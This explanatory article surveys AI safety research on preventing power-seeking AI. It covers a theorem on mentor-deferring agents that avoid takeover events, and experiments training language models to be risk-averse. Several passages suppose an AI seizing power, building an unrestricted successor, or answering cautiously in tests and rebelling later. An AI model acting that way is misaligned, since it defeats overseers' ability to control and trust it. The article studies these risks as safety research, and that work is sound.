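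Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. For any fixed shortfall, the expected number of steps on which the agent falls at least that far short of its best mentor is of order T^(2/3) after T steps, apart from an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. The expected share of such steps therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

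The share of time under mentor control also shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With γ at 0.99, the schedule in the theorem still gives mentors control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and that share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps. The bound on regret is also very loose when L is large. With L at 1,000, it rules out no level of regret until the agent has taken more than 10²⁰ steps. The agent may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

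The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects an event. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own optimising policy will never cause the event before a mentor does. If a short program could recognise a seizure of power and no mentor ever attempted one, the agent would never attempt one either.

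The proof relies on the agent assigning some probability to every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that the world behaves exactly as it has so far until the event happens, and that every reward from then on is −L. No experience can refute this hypothesis before the event occurs. Its probability depends mainly on the length of the program that detects the event, so a sufficiently large L brings the agent's expected value after the event down to −1 or below. The agent predicts this and avoids the action.

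Unlike a payment, this protection doesn't depend on the rebellion being likely to fail. Even if the agent had good evidence that it could overpower everyone, it would fear what might happen afterwards. But each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the required L, so for a 100-bit program, L would have to be more than 10³⁰, even if C were zero.

The agent also cannot tell good new events from bad ones. If a simple program can recognise a result that no mentor could achieve, the same theorem may imply that the agent will not achieve it either. The guarantee also requires that mentors never cause the harmful event themselves, even when they take over in situations the agent created. And the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

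No computer can run the agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that was pessimistic about which of several models of the world was true. They showed how to limit such an agent to events that a program can detect quickly, but it would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could learn similar caution, and say that experiments are needed to show whether the agent can be both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

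### Training risk aversion into AI systems

Forethought suggests several ordinary training methods, such as describing AIs as risk-averse in the documents that define their character. A more direct method is to train an AI to make the right choices when offered real gambles. The stakes must be large enough for the preference to show. With α at 0.01, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $4.88 to the AI, compared with $5 to a risk-neutral one. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38, compared with $50. With α at 0.000001, a similar difference would appear only at around a million dollars.

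Another method leaves an AI's ordinary reinforcement learning unchanged but pays it according to the reward it earns. The payments rise faster than the return, by just enough to keep the utility of the money proportional to the return. With α at 0.01 and no discounting, an AI that started with nothing would get $29 for a return of 0.25, $69 for 0.5 and $139 for 0.75. No sum of money has a utility of 1 on this scale, so the return must stay below 1, and the method therefore needs a cap on reward.

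The AI can then do well in training by maximising the expected utility of its money. But it can do equally well by ignoring the money and maximising reward, so the method doesn't by itself determine which preference the AI learns. With a pass/fail reward, the method cannot teach risk aversion, because every AI that wants money will maximise its chance of the higher payment. Forethought suggests adding penalties for long answers or letting the AI bet on its own success.

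Some evidence suggests that training at low stakes affects choices at high ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, choose cautiously between small gambles. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes.

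In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead taught models a general character. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse AI, which included the CARA formula with α set to 0.01. They put a description in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, without the description, to match the first copy's probabilities on 960 open-ended situations that involved uncertainty. They used two Qwen and two Gemma models, and tested them on Zhang and colleagues' questions, which offer explicit gambles.

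One question gives the model a hypothetical $70,000 and a choice between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With either option, it loses everything if the gamble fails. The CARA answer is the smaller prize, because at these stakes an AI with α at 0.01 chooses almost entirely by the chance of losing, which is 14% for the smaller prize and 22% for the larger.

The Gemma models learned to make almost the same choices as their teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. The results were different when the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by embedding the choice in a larger task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". On these questions, the best Qwen models made the CARA choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. These were the best of twelve versions of each model,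 so the comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. For the Gemma models, training directly on gambles worked at least as well.

Training also made the larger Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, too cautious. It rejected every favourable gamble in a test of how precisely it had learned the intended degree of caution. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. If this carried over to real payments, promises to pay an AI in five years would be less effective. Dhoot and colleagues therefore recommend auditing such descriptions carefully before anyone relies on them for safety.

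Some language models are already somewhat cautious without being trained to avoid risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse, even when prompts pushed against this effect. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% when the gamble had an expected value of $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

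These models are far less cautious than either version of Forethought's AI. A 50% chance of $20 million would be worth about $69 to an AI with α at 0.01, and about $693,000 to one with α at 0.000001. Even the second AI would give up 93% of the gamble's expected value in exchange for a guaranteed payment. The models' caution increases with the stakes, which is the right direction, but *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* suggests that they may be reproducing human attitudes from their training data.

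Most of these experiments used imaginary money, and none gave models a real chance to seize power. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but admits that an enormous gap would remain. An AI that already had ambitious goals could also give cautious answers in every test and rebel later. Forethought hopes that companies could teach risk aversion before an AI became capable of such deception. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples, though later training may quickly undo a preference learned so fast.
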